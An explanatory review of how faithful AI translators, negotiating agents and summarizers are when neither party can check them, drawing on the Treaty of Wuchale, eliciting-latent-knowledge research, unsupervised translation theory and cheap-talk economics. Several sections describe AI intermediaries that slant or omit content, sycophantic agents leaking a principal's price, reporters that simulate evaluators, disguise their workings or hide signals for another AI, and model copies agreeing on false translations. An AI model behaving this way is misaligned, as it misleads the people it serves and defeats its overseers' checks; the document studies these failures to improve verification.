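# Faithfulness of AI intermediaries whose output neither party can verify

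## One AI between two parties who cannot check it

An AI intermediary conveys meaning from one party to another. It may translate a conversation, negotiate for an absent client, or summarize a file that an official has no time to read. It is faithful to the degree that it conveys the original meaning without adding, dropping, changing or slanting anything that matters to the receiver. The people who depend on it can seldom judge its faithfulness themselves, because each sees only one side of the exchange. This problem is much older than AI, and a treaty of 1889 is an unusually well documented case.

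### The Treaty of Wuchale

On 2 May 1889 Menelik II, the new Emperor of Ethiopia, and Count Pietro Antonelli, envoy of the Kingdom of Italy, signed a treaty of friendship at Wuchale, with one text in Italian and one in Amharic. *The Protectorate Paragraph of the Wichalē Treaty* (Rubenson, 1964) translates both versions of Article 17 almost literally. In the Italian, the Emperor "consents to avail himself" of the Italian government for all his business with other powers, while in the Amharic "it shall be possible for him to communicate" with the kings of Europe with Italy's assistance. The Italian government took the Italian text to mean that Ethiopia had handed over its foreign policy, and in October 1889 it notified the other powers on that basis.

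Menelik worked from the Amharic text and depended on his interpreter, Yosef, for anything else, while the ministers in Rome worked from the Italian. Antonelli and Yosef were the intermediaries. By Antonelli's account, they entered Menelik's corrections step by step, Antonelli in the Italian text and Yosef in the Amharic. The Italian version of a further clause declares that the two texts agree perfectly and have the same authority, but the Amharic version of that clause is shorter and less explicit.

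Menelik learned of the Italian claim more or less by accident, from the British and German replies to letters he sent directly to Queen Victoria, Kaiser Wilhelm II and the French president in December 1889. He had already asked Antonelli whether the clause meant he had to use the Italian government out of friendship or out of obligation. Antonelli answered friendship, according to his own memorandum. That matched the Amharic text, so it gave Menelik no reason to look further. In a letter to King Umberto, quoted in TheCollector's *Treaty of Wuchale*, he protested, "I have not made any treaty which obliges me to do so." He renounced the treaty in 1893, and in the war that followed, Italy was defeated at Adwa in 1896.

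Antonelli was human, and he was not neutral because he represented one of the parties. But an AI intermediary is often in the same position relative to the texts and their readers.

### Who sees the source and who sees the rendering

The source is what the first party said or wrote, and the rendering is the version that reaches the second party. Only someone who has both and understands both can judge the rendering. At Wuchale, Menelik had both texts but did not know Italian.

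Ordinary people rely every day on machine translations they cannot check. *Translation in the Hands of Many* (Savoldi, Ramponi and colleagues, 2025) describes how machine translation spread from professionals, who revised the output before anyone relied on it, to a public that uses it unrevised, including in healthcare, migration and emergency services. These users often know little or nothing of one of the two languages. Someone skimming a foreign web page may not know the language it was written in, while someone sending a message abroad may not know the language it is translated into. In a conversation, the two people switch between these positions at every turn.

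Negotiation by proxy, in which an AI agent deals with a counterparty on a principal's behalf, adds a second channel. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, model this with an agent that is briefed by the principal in one conversation and talks to the counterparty in another. The counterparty never sees the first conversation directly. The agent also reports back to the principal, so it produces renderings in both directions. Li's employer, Pine AI, already sells an agent that disputes bills by phone. The simulated negotiation in Liu's *Faithful Delegates?* (2026) logs whether the agent has asked for approval of an amount that the counterparty never offered. Liu treats this as a warning sign rather than a breach, since the agent may only be seeking permission for a counter-proposal.

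To represent someone faithfully in a negotiation, an agent may need to withhold information. In Li and Shi's example, a woman asks $15,000 for her used car and tells her agent not to reveal that she would accept $12,000. When the buyer asks for her lowest price, the agent reveals it. The answer is accurate, but it betrays her. *Loyal Agents* (2026) sets sensible limits on what an agent may withhold. The agent may choose which facts to disclose from those the principal is entitled to keep private, but it must always be truthful, and legal and safety duties come first. An agent may therefore withhold information from the counterparty that it must not withhold from its principal.

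A summary for a decision-maker is an odd case because the reader usually has the source too. A minister with a two-page summary of a 300-page consultation could compare them, but she doesn't have time. The people who wrote the 300 pages have time to check at least their own part, but they normally never see the summary.

### How far checking is possible

Sometimes nobody can check the AI's translation at all. In *On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators*, Paradise, Gruber and Kalai (2025) ask how anyone could validate an AI that translated whale communication into English, given that it might produce fluent, plausible and false sentences. They propose translating the exchange turn by turn, then testing whether the English turns make more sense in their original order than shuffled. Sentences invented without regard to the whales should make about as much sense in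 any order. They tested this on constructed languages and on human languages with little data, where correct translations exist, and the score correlated highly with a standard evaluation against those translations. The test probably misses consistent errors, since a translator that swapped two meanings throughout might still produce turns in a sensible order. An unrecorded conversation between two people can end up just as impossible to check, because even a bilingual expert would have no original words to compare with the translation.

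Most translations can be checked by paying a third person who knows both languages. In *Status and technology in the professionalisation of translators*, Pym, Orrego-Carmona and Torres-Simón (2016) point out that clients often pay for a translation because they cannot do it themselves, so they cannot judge the result. They rely instead on outside signals of trustworthiness, such as experience, qualifications, accreditation and word of mouth. These signals describe the translator rather than the particular translation, and they are easy to copy online. Pym and colleagues discuss a directory of scammers who stole real translators' identities and sent clients unedited machine output. With an AI intermediary, the client has a brand name and perhaps some test scores to go on, and paying a person to check every message would cancel most of the saving.

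A party may also be able to check the intermediary's work later, from its consequences, as Menelik did. Economists use the term credence good for a service whose quality the buyer struggles to judge even after using it. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), which simulates such markets with AI buyers and sellers, notes that fraud or negligence by the expert is often impossible to prove. Waiting for consequences is also a weak safeguard in negotiation. In Liu's simulation, a counterparty that learns the principal's limit offers exactly that amount and refuses to move. The principal then sees a deal within the limits she set, with no sign that her agent gave away a better one.

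The minister can check the summary against her 300 pages in principle but not in practice, though the effort depends on what she is looking for. She may need only minutes to find the passage behind a doubtful sentence, but to learn what the summary left out she has to read all 300 pages, which the summary was meant to spare her.

### How a rendering can go wrong

Suppose a patient tells a doctor through an AI interpreter, "I've had chest pain since Tuesday, mostly on the stairs. My brother thinks it's my heart." The translation can be unfaithful in at least five ways.

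- Addition puts in something the source does not contain: "I've had chest pain since Tuesday, and it spreads to my arm."
- Omission leaves something out: "I've had chest pain since Tuesday," with no mention of the stairs.
- Substitution replaces one meaning with another: "I've had stomach pain since Tuesday."
- Wrong attribution gives a statement to the wrong person: "I think it's my heart."
- Changed emphasis keeps the facts and shifts their weight: "My brother is worried about my heart, though really it's only some chest pain on the stairs since Tuesday."

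Human interpreters make such errors too, and hospital studies have counted them. Research on machine translation has mostly concentrated on hallucination, or output that the source does not support. The test set in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023) distinguishes faithful translations, incomplete ones that miss part of the source, and "detached" ones with large segments unrelated to it. For scoring, it groups the incomplete translations with the faithful ones as non-hallucinations, so a detector that lets a dropped sentence through is scored as correct. That is reasonable for a study of hallucination, but the score is a poor measure of whether the doctor heard about the stairs. Annotators for *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (2022) marked under-translation separately, but the reported results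 fold that label into a residual category of other errors. Neither scheme has a separate label for wrong attribution or changed emphasis, the distortions an interested party would find most convenient because every fact in the translation can still pass a check.

### Four causes that look alike

A random error has no direction. Over many renderings, slips of this sort favour one party about as often as the other.

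A bias learned in training pushes in a particular direction, even if nobody intended it to. Li and Shi blame such a bias for agents that give in to the counterparty. Training on human ratings teaches language models to defer to whoever is speaking to them, a tendency known as sycophancy, and in a negotiation the speaker is the other side.

Divided loyalty means that the intermediary, its maker or its deployer gains from what the intermediary passes on or leaves out. A shop's translation assistant answers to the shop, and a negotiating agent might earn its maker a fee for each deal closed. *Loyal Agents* warns that failures of loyalty particularly harm users with less power or expertise to detect them.

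Deliberate deception also requires that the system represents the source correctly internally but renders it differently in order to create a false belief. Distortion that favours someone's interests is self-serving mediation, whether or not it is deliberate. The term is useful because outsiders can sometimes establish that a distortion favours someone without establishing intent.

If a landlord says he wants $1,900 a month, or $1,800 on a two-year lease, and a tenant's agent reports only the $1,900, the agent may have made a random error. Training may have taught it to trim conditions for brevity. Its maker may profit from quick signatures, or the model may have hidden the cheaper offer on purpose. The report reads the same in all four cases. To use invented numbers, if an honest agent drops a condition like this in 2% of its reports, a slanted one does so in 10%, and one agent in a hundred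 is slanted, then a tenant who catches one such omission should put the chance of a slant at about 5%. If the slanted agent deliberately drops conditions only as often as an honest one does, the chance stays at 1%. Telling a slant from random error takes many reports and something to compare them with.

Historians of Wuchale had far more evidence than a single sentence and still disagreed. Rubenson holds Antonelli responsible. Antonelli knew some Amharic and had worded the Italian draft himself, turning an earlier Italian offer to act as the Emperor's "postman" into an obligation. Giglio (1964), in *Article 17 of the Treaty of Uccialli*, argues that Menelik refused the obligation, both men agreed on an option, and Antonelli, who gave spoken understandings more weight than written ones, simply left the old wording in the Italian text. On this account the trouble began later, when Prime Minister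 Francesco Crispi exploited the clause against Antonelli's advice. Some Italian writers had blamed Yosef. These historians can agree on the wording of Article 17 and still disagree about what Antonelli knew and wanted. Rubenson searched the Italian archives for the drafts that might settle the question but did not find them. Blair, in *The Underhand World of Colonial Translation*, leaves open whether the cause was error, negligence or subterfuge, but counts it against Antonelli that he never told Menelik afterwards that the Amharic text was the real agreement. This evidence from Antonelli's conduct seems stronger than anything in the two texts.

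### Adequacy, fluency, references and judges

Measuring faithfulness requires two terms from the evaluation of machine translation. Adequacy is how much of the source's meaning a rendering keeps, and fluency is how well it reads. A fluent rendering can still be seriously wrong. For example, "take two tablets a day" is flawless English but a dangerous rendering of an instruction to take two a week. A receiver who lacks the source can judge only fluency. Clumsy wording can alert them to a problem, but Savoldi and colleagues cite earlier research in which fluent output and smooth dialogue gave a false impression of reliability. They add that large language models make this worse because their tone stays confident even when the content is wrong.

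Researchers usually score adequacy by having a program or a person measure how close the system's output comes to a reference, which is a rendering or label made by a competent human and assumed to be right. Making a reference requires a bilingual person or a patient reader, and the intermediary is needed because its users don't have one. A test with references therefore measures a system in conditions its users will not have. References also contain mistakes. The guide to the human evaluation in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* includes the warning "it is not always accurate!" about the reference translation beside each German sentence.

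Human scoring is slow, so researchers increasingly use an LLM judge, a language model prompted to score or compare the outputs of other models. *A Critical Study of Automatic Evaluation in Sign Language Translation* (2025) includes a complete prompt for such a judge. The judge receives a human reference and a machine translation, and must answer with one of four labels: no hallucination, a small one (one or two invented words), a partial one (at least three), or a full one (nearly every word). The prompt defines a hallucinated word as one unrelated to the source, but the judge is not given the source and has to rely on the reference instead. Because the scale only counts invented words, one invented word is a small hallucination whether it is "very" or "not", and omissions are ignored.

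Researchers can at least check one AI judge against another. Li and Shi scored their negotiating agents with two language models and compared three on a sample of 60 transcripts. The three agreed perfectly on which transcripts showed harm, with a kappa of 1.0 (a statistic that discounts agreement by chance). But the sample contained only clear passes and clear failures, and Li and Shi caution that verdicts on borderline outputs depend on the judge. Agreement also does not establish that a verdict is right, since models with similar training can share a mistake.

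Liu avoids the problem by not using a judge for the headline results. The simulation gives each private fact a distinctive string, such as an account balance or a licence number, and a program searches the agent's messages for it. The search gives the same result every time and needs no interpretation, but it will miss some hints. Li and Shi's car-selling agent, for example, also told the buyer that the seller "seems pretty motivated", which weakens her position without revealing a number. The method also works only because Liu invented the principal and wrote down her secrets in advance, and no one has such a list for a real tenant and landlord.

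## Theory of a translation that nobody can read

References, bilingual raters and lists of planted secrets all depend on someone who knows what the source means. Several theorists have asked what is possible without such a person. Their answers range from an impossibility proof to a guarantee of success, mostly because they assume different things about the translator.

### Klingon without a dictionary

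Paul Christiano (2020), in *Unsupervised translation as a safety problem*, imagines a language model trained on large amounts of text in English and in Klingon, the alien language from *Star Trek*. None of the texts are paired with translations, and nobody speaks both languages. The model becomes fluent in each. It can predict how a Klingon sentence will continue, so in some sense it has learned what the words mean, and it should be able to express a Klingon sentence in English. Where English has no equivalent, Christiano would accept an explanation, for example that a word names a small animal, probably something like a frog. The hard part is finding a training objective that rewards the model for translating or explaining as well as it can.

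Developers often train a model by having people compare two of its outputs and rewarding the one they prefer. A rater who knows no Klingon can reward a translation only for being fluent or fitting her expectations, so the model will learn to produce translations with those qualities. Techniques for translating without paired texts already existed in 2020, and Christiano found them impressive. But he saw no reason to believe they used everything the model had learned, and as far as he knew they could not indicate uncertainty about a word.

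Debate, in which two AIs argue for opposite answers before a less informed judge, doesn't easily help. Suppose one debater claims that "qapla" means "great success" and the other that it means "minor success". They can quote passages containing the word, but each passage is weak evidence, so the judge would have to average over many. To interpret any single passage, the debaters must first agree on the rest of its words, which may be just as hard. The debater with the right answer may also be unable to produce the evidence for it, just as someone who speaks good Spanish cannot list all the texts that gave her her sense of a word. Christiano expects the same problem wherever a model's intuitive judgment, such as that a business plan will make money, rests on more data than the model can present.

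He offers a tentative way round this, with a second model as a helper:

1. While the language model trains, train a helper to explain what Klingon phrases mean.
2. Show a person part of a Klingon text and have her predict the next word, using the helper's explanations.
3. Adjust the helper so that her predictions improve.
4. Have her use the same helper to judge proposed translations, and train the translator on her judgments.

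The scheme's predictions can be checked, because the Klingon text contains the next word. But a helper can improve them without explaining the text truthfully. One commenter on the post imagines a list of fruit in which the next word is the Klingon for "pineapple". The helper could tell the predictor the word, or say that the text is about a spiky fruit that goes on pizza. Christiano had noted that the helper might turn out to be another copy of the Klingon model. To exclude that, the designers need a good prior over helpers, which is an advance judgment about which helpers are plausible. He had no credible way to write one down for complex programs, and he called the whole scheme a "vague hope".

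The comments are a little more optimistic. One proposes a debate between two complete English–Klingon dictionaries, in which the judge picks a random passage and decides which dictionary helps her more. A reply points out that, after some repairs, this becomes the helper scheme again, because a person with a dictionary is a mediocre translator and next-word prediction is probably the best measure of help. The reply adds that a crude prior may be enough here, because the designers could insist that the helper mostly explain terms without deciding which meanings are likelier. Another commenter suggests that wrong meanings would show up as wrong predictions, though perhaps not often enough. That seems right for confusing "shark" with "herring", but confusing great success with minor success would hardly change anyone's guess at the next word.

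The comments also include a shortcut in which the model completes an English sentence reporting what researchers concluded about a Klingon phrase. The objection is that the completion at best predicts what human researchers would conclude, and the model may know more than they would.

### What the model knows and what a person would believe

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, treats that gap as a general problem. In its example, an AI protects a diamond by operating a vault too complicated for its owner to follow. A predictor forecasts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, people rate the forecast videos, and the AI chooses actions whose videos they like. Some of those actions swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. To forecast the picture correctly, the predictor has to represent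 the tampering in its internal state. People cannot read that state, so the researchers add an intermediary, called a reporter, which reads it and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?"

Training could produce either of two reporters. The *direct translator* reports where the diamond is according to the predictor's internal state. The *human simulator* reports what a person would believe after watching the video. If z is the internal state and v(z) is the video it leads to, the direct translator computes T(z) and the human simulator computes H(v(z)), where T maps the internal state to the diamond's location and H maps a video to the conclusions a person would draw from it.

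People can label training cases only where they are confident about what happened. In all those cases T(z) = H(v(z)), so the two reporters give the same answers and get the same score. Their answers differ only when the camera fools the person, which is when she needs a reporter. If people mislabel a few training cases, the human simulator scores better than the other reporter because it copies their mistakes.

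Christiano and his co-authors try to separate the two with better labels. Someone who plans the tampering can label cases that would fool an onlooker, but the reporter could then simulate a more careful onlooker who checks for every trick a human might think of. AI assistants trained by debate or similar methods could teach the labellers more. Even if that works perfectly, they argue, training may give the predictor knowledge more efficiently than any assistant can explain it to people, in which case the labellers would still miss some tricks.

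They also try penalties on the reporter's inner workings. A human simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning, so a penalty on complexity might eliminate it. But direct translation gets more complex as the predictor grows and the simulator does not, so with a large enough predictor the penalty favours the simulator. Another penalty targets inconsistency, such as admitting tampering in one case and denying it in a nearly identical one. They argue that a simulator might learn to look consistent as well, but concede that this argument is "very far from watertight".

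In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center held a contest for better ideas. Its *ELK prize results* describes 197 proposals and the counterexamples to most of them. Some entrants wanted to reward reporters whose answers differ between situations that look the same on camera, but a reporter could satisfy that by picking answers at random. Others wanted to search the reporter for traces of a model of human beliefs, which an obfuscated simulator would hide. The most common prize-winning idea was to require that the answers be useful to a second AI, for instance in guessing the predictor's internal state. The reporter could then hide information for the second AI in its phrasing, or in its answers to questions that no person can check, and the answers would not need to be true.

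All of these failures are theoretical. The Center drops a proposal as soon as it finds one coherent case, however unlikely, in which the proposal fails, so these failures are little evidence of how often real training would produce a human simulator. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a solution for the worst case exists.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues have since proved a version of the negative result (*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, 2026). They define an honest answer as the one that the AI's model of the world makes most probable, and they consider AIs that perform as well as possible under any change of circumstances. If these AIs can learn to predict mistakes that the evaluator makes during training, they all end up simulating the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an AI that simulates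 the evaluator.

The second theorem covers training that scores an AI on its behaviour and does not favour any one of the AIs that behave equally well. Real training methods do favour some solutions, such as simpler ones, and this could help or hurt. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the AI and its developers divide the world into the same variables, so every Klingon word would have an English equivalent. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to avoid the problem by varying the quality of oversight during training, so that the model learns to answer as an ideal evaluator would want. The model must still extrapolate to that ideal evaluator, which people could not provide during training.

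Developers already use translators of this kind. Anthropic (2026) trained pairs of models called natural language autoencoders, in which one model describes another model's internal state in English and a second model reconstructs the state from the description. Anthropic's announcement, *Natural language autoencoders*, explains that nobody can check the description directly, so the test is how well the state is reconstructed. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a description may contain enough to identify a state and still be wrong about it, a weakness this test shares with back-translation. The readable English isn't evidence of accuracy either, because the developers train for it separately, first on written summaries and then with a penalty for drifting from that style.

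The method has still been useful. Its descriptions suggested that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was treating an English-speaking user as Russian, and this led Anthropic's researchers to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. They could check the training data without trusting the descriptions. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) proposes testing individual claims by reversing one in a description and measuring how much worse the reconstruction becomes.

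### Why wrong translations produce nonsense

Research on whales has produced a more hopeful result. In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) prove that under certain conditions a learner can find an accurate translator without any paired texts. They reason that a wrong translator sooner or later produces something implausible. For example, the language model GPT-3 assigned "The calf nursed from its mother" more than 1,000 times the probability of the same sentence with "father". Over many texts, the translator with the most plausible output should be the right one.

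The formal version starts with a set Θ of candidate translators and makes three assumptions. First, Θ contains the correct translator, the one a mermaid fluent in both languages would use. Second, every candidate is one-to-one, so it never translates two different source texts into the same English. Third, the learner has a prior ρ that scores how plausible any English text is as a translation and gives every correct translation a score above zero. Given m source texts x₁, …, xₘ, the learner picks the candidate f that maximizes the product ρ(f(x₁)) × … × ρ(f(xₘ)). The error of f is the probability that it translates a source text differently from the mermaid.

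In the simpler of two model languages, a random fraction α of all possible texts, at most half, is nonsense in both languages, like "I died 3 times tomorrow". With at least 99% probability,

error ≤ C · ln|Θ| / (α · min(m, |T|)),

where C is a constant, |Θ| is the number of candidates and |T| is the number of different texts in the source language. More shared nonsense, more data and a richer language all reduce the error. A larger set of candidates increases it, because some wrong ones will avoid nonsense by luck. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a nearly matching lower bound for some sets of candidates, so no cleverer learner could do much better in general.

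If half of all texts are nonsense and the translator takes 100 bits to specify, the constants in the full theorem imply that an error of 1% requires about 91,000 source texts from a language that has at least 1.45 million. A translator with five billion parameters would need more than four trillion source texts, even at one bit per parameter. The theorem therefore guarantees little about real systems, though they may perform far better than its bound.

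The second model gives the language some structure. Its sentences state relations between things, such as which animal eats which. If only one Welsh sentence repeats a word, "bwytaodd siarc siarc", and only one English sentence does, "sharks eat sharks", then "siarc" probably means "shark", and the other words follow from the sentences they share with it. Here the bound is

error ≤ C · [ log n / (α²d) + (1/α) · √(r log n / m) ].

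English has words for n things, and the source language has words for r of them. Each thing has d relations on average, and α now measures how far the two languages agree about those relations. The second term of the bound shrinks as source texts accumulate. The first does not, because two words may play the same part in everything anyone says, and no amount of text can then distinguish them. More relations per thing reduce the first term, so a more complex language is easier to translate, perhaps the theory's most surprising consequence. Goldwasser and colleagues tested both models only on small synthetic languages, and their bounds leave out the time needed to find the best candidate.

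This result is compatible with the human simulator because the two concern different translators. A translator that makes up English its readers find plausible would score very well on ρ. Goldwasser and colleagues exclude it by keeping the candidates simple. They argue that a translator does not need to encode facts such as that calves nurse from their mothers, so it can be much smaller than a language model. In 2022 they compared a leading translation system of five billion parameters with GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The argument is weaker now because many people translate with general language models, which do encode such facts and could generate a consistent but invented story about calves. With candidates that complex, the bound guarantees nothing unless the amount of source text is enormous.

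### ShufflEval on real and invented languages

ShufflEval, the shuffle test from Paradise and colleagues, shows the translator only one segment at a time to keep it from inventing such a story. The judge, GPT-5, then compares the true order of the English segments with each of ten shuffles. It makes each comparison twice, with the positions swapped, to cancel any preference for the first option. The score is the share of comparisons that the true order wins, so 0.5 is chance. A perfect translation can also score 0.5 if the order of the segments carries no information, as with the paper's imaginary cows, who keep saying "I'm here. Where are you?"

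Paradise and colleagues tested ShufflEval on ten real languages with little data, using ten Wikipedia articles in each and the English articles on the same subjects. Fifteen OpenAI models translated the first six paragraphs of each non-English article. GPT-4 scored the translations against the English articles, and the researchers compared those scores with ShufflEval's. They also had GPT-5 invent ten languages for alien species, with ten texts in each. The speakers of one language, Sidiku, split into as many as 64 pieces of rock that share a mind and converse through tremors in the ground.

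| Correlation between ShufflEval and reference-based scores | Wikipedia | Invented languages |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged for each translator | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Averaged for each language | 0.86 | 0.94 |

For single Wikipedia articles, the correlation was only 0.54. Averaging removes noise, some of which arises because the English articles are not direct translations of the originals. The averages suggest that ShufflEval can rank translation systems quite well, but the single-article correlation is more relevant to someone who needs to know whether one particular conversation was translated correctly.

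The invented languages are weaker evidence than they look, because GPT-5 created them, wrote the texts and the reference translations, served as one of the translators and judged the order. The translators also received a long description of each language, including its grammar and vocabulary, which nobody can supply for whales. The experiment does show that the judge can handle very strange subject matter, since it recognized the true order of the English versions of these texts 94% of the time.

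ShufflEval is good at catching wholesale invention. One Wikipedia article in Santali, a language of eastern India, describes a disused railway line in the city of Patna. Given all six paragraphs at once, GPT-3.5 produced an essay about wild animals and GPT-4 produced one about a religious text. When they had to translate the article paragraph by paragraph, their inventions did not follow from one paragraph to the next, and both models failed the shuffle test. GPT-3.5 moved from forest fires to a thirsty crow and then a tiger. A language model that scores the English alone can easily miss invention in a whole-article translation. Paradise and colleagues used one to rate such translations by GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini, and over 94% of each model's output scored at least 90 out of 100. Yet many of GPT-4o-mini's highly rated translations scored zero against the reference.

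Smaller inventions are harder to catch. GPT-5 recognized the railway in both versions, but its translations differ on what the railway minister did. In the whole-article version, he renewed the line in 1962–63, while in the paragraph version, he had two new roads built in response to a "Naga movement". At least one of these is wrong, and the English article supports the renewal. The paragraph version would probably still do well on ShufflEval, because its dates mostly run forward from 1862 and a judge could order the paragraphs by dates alone. Paradise and colleagues acknowledge that if segments began with increasing numbers, a translator that got only the numbers right might score perfectly.

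### Translators with a reason to mislead

The models in the ShufflEval experiments had no reason to mislead anyone, and their inventions look like failures to read the source. The theorems of Goldwasser and colleagues don't address motive, but they assume that an honest translator is among the candidates and that the learner chooses by plausibility. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss a strategic translator only informally. In one example, a separate adversary translates each paragraph. Each adversary knows the true meaning and wants to mistranslate it without making the whole text implausible. One adversary changes "reef" to "ocean basin" in a whale's remark about turtles at a reef. If the next paragraph still mentions the reef, GPT-3 assigns the text a probability about 10,000 times lower than that of the honest version. If the adversaries coordinate and write "basin" throughout, the text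 is still about 1,000 times less likely than the honest version, presumably because turtles don't gather in deep water. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that a liar would be caught given enough text.

This works for lies that contradict known facts, but a self-interested intermediary can usually avoid those. The tenant's agent that passed on the landlord's $1,900 rent and left out the cheaper two-year lease reported nothing implausible. The main theorems assume a one-to-one translator, which rules out this kind of omission, because a translator that drops the second offer gives two different sources the same English. The theorems also count errors as a share of all texts, so a translator with an error of 1% might get every price wrong if no more than 1% of texts mention prices.

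ShufflEval tends to miss consistent errors, so it would probably pass a translator that raised every price by 5%. The method also depends on the translator seeing only one segment at a time. A live interpreter remembers earlier turns and could use them to keep a false account coherent.

The work on eliciting latent knowledge does not assume honesty. A human simulator can mislead without a motive, because it only gives the answers that training rewarded, but the Alignment Research Center also allows for reporters that disguise their workings or pass hidden signals. Christiano's Klingon scheme doesn't assume honesty either, and one commenter warns that a debater might manipulate the judge. Methods that work without this assumption would be much more useful to the tenant, but so far the theory has mostly produced reasons why they might fail.

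Keeping translators apart seems the most practical idea in this literature, because adversarial translators that can't communicate contradict each other. It is less safe with copies of one model, which may produce the same false translation without communicating.

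## Incentives and the comparison of independent reports

Economists usually start with an informant who has interests of their own, a case the theory of translation leaves out. They ask how much a receiver can still learn from such an informant, and which checks or rewards would make it in the informant's interest to be honest.

### What a biased informant can convey

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the standard model. A sender knows a number that a receiver needs to choose an action. The sender can say anything without penalty, the receiver cannot check it, and both know how far their interests differ.

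Suppose a tenant wants to know the lowest rent a landlord would accept, which is equally likely to be anything from $1,000 to $2,000. A broker knows the figure. The tenant would like to offer exactly that amount, since a lower offer fails and a higher one wastes money, while the broker would like her to offer $50 more. Each one's loss is the square of the difference between the actual offer and the offer they prefer. If the $1,000 range is rescaled to length 1, the broker's bias b is 0.05.

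The broker can't simply name the figure. If the tenant took him literally, he would add $50. If she then subtracted $50, he would add $100, and so on without end. He can do better by being vague. Suppose he says only which of several ranges the figure lies in, and she offers the midpoint of that range. When the figure lies exactly on the boundary between two ranges, he must be indifferent between naming the lower one and the upper one, or he would misreport figures close to the boundary. The offer he wants is b above the boundary, so it has to lie halfway between the two midpoints. If the lower range has length L and the upper one length L′, this means

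L/2 + b = L′/2 − b, so L′ = L + 4b.

Each range must therefore be 4b longer than the one below it, which is 0.2 when b is 0.05. Three ranges of length L, L + 0.2 and L + 0.4 fill the scale if L is 0.133. Four ranges would need a total length of more than 0 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2, but the scale is 1 long. So the broker can send at most three distinguishable messages: below $1,133, between $1,133 and $1,467, and above $1,467. The tenant responds with offers of about $1,067, $1,300 and $1,733. Her typical error (the root mean square) is $126, compared with $289 if he tells her nothing. With a bias of $250 or more, two ranges no longer fit, so the broker cannot convey any information.

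Crawford and Sobel prove that communication takes this form of ranges under much more general conditions. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects errors in one of the proofs, and the theorem stands. In the lecture slides *Cheap Talk*, Dean (2017) cautions that there is always another equilibrium in which the sender babbles and the receiver ignores him. He also cautions that the words are arbitrary, so the broker could use the names of football teams for his three ranges as long as the tenant knew the code. Translation differs because the receiver takes the words at their ordinary meaning and has no code to correct for the translator's interests.

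### When an unfaithful go-between helps

Suppose an AI sits between the broker and the tenant. *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009) analyses a neutral go-between in the same model and finds that it is useful only if it adds noise. Relaying the broker's messages, or censoring some of them, doesn't help, because the broker could have sent the edited version himself.

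The idea goes back to an example by the economist Roger Myerson, which Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) retell in *Noisy talk*. A sender has a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time, and he releases it in only one of two situations. If it arrives, the receiver knows which situation the sender is in. If it doesn't, the receiver can't tell whether it got lost or was never sent. That doubt softens his reaction to silence, and it can make communication possible where it would be impossible with a reliable messenger.

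The formulas of Goltsman and colleagues can be applied to the tenant's case, with the broker's bias set at $200. In a single direct message, he can only distinguish rents below $1,100 from rents above, and she offers $1,050 or $1,550 accordingly. The best go-between passes on every "low" but changes one "high" in sixteen to "low". The tenant knows this, so she raises her offer after "low" to $1,200. That makes the broker more willing to say "low", and he now says it for every rent up to $1,200. After "high", she offers $1,600. Her typical error falls from $247 to $231, even though the go-between deliberately misreports some messages.

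This gain arises only when the conflict of interest is moderate. Goltsman and colleagues show that two rounds of direct conversation do as well as the best go-between if the bias is at most 1/8 of the range, and that no communication helps if it is above 1/2. Between those values, the best go-between beats any direct conversation of limited length. With the original bias of $50, the best go-between would reduce the tenant's typical error by less than a dollar compared with one direct message.

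The tenant could do far better by giving up control. Goltsman and colleagues also consider binding arbitration, under which the best rule lets the informed party have his preferred action up to a cap. The tenant would commit to offering whatever the broker names, up to $1,950. He would add his $50, and her typical error would be about $48. Her justified suspicion of a slightly biased broker harms her more than the bias itself. But she has to commit in advance, because once she hears the figure she will want to subtract the $50.

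A mediator with interests of its own can help too. Ivanov (2010), in *Communication via a strategic mediator*, proves that for any bias between the two parties, some self-interested mediator serves the receiver as well as the best neutral one. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* explains that a mediator biased in the opposite direction from the informant blurs the informant's messages for its own reasons, which makes exaggeration less worthwhile. *A strategic mediator who is biased into the same direction* reports that a mediator biased in the same direction as the informant can also help, but only if direct communication would have conveyed some information.

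*Hierarchical cheap talk* (Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada, 2013) reaches a less encouraging result for messages that pass through a chain of self-interested go-betweens. If nobody in the chain randomizes, the go-betweens cannot improve on direct communication, whatever their order. They can improve on it when they do randomize, so a biased go-between has to be unpredictable to help.

These results are hard to apply to an AI product because in all of them the receiver knows the direction and size of everyone's bias. When the go-between is neutral, she also knows the rule it follows. The tenant can gain from an AI that changes one "high" in sixteen because she adjusts her offers to that rate. A tenant who believes the AI is faithful does not adjust, and she cannot tell the altered messages from the others. To adjust her offers, she would need an estimate of how often the AI distorts messages and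 in whose favour.

### Checking a sample

The obvious way to get an independent report is to pay a bilingual person to check some messages. Suppose 2% of an intermediary's messages contain a distortion and the checker examines 100 at random. She will find at least one distortion with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 0.87. She would need to check 149 messages to raise that to 95%. If only one message in a thousand contains a distortion, the chance that 100 checks will find one is under 10%. A clean sample of 100 rules out only distortion rates above about 3%, at 95% confidence.

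This calculation assumes that the checker recognizes every distortion she sees. If she notices only half of them, the chance of catching at least one falls from 0.87 to 0.63. A change in emphasis is easy to miss when messages are checked one at a time. When distortion is rare, many of an imperfect checker's alarms will also be false.

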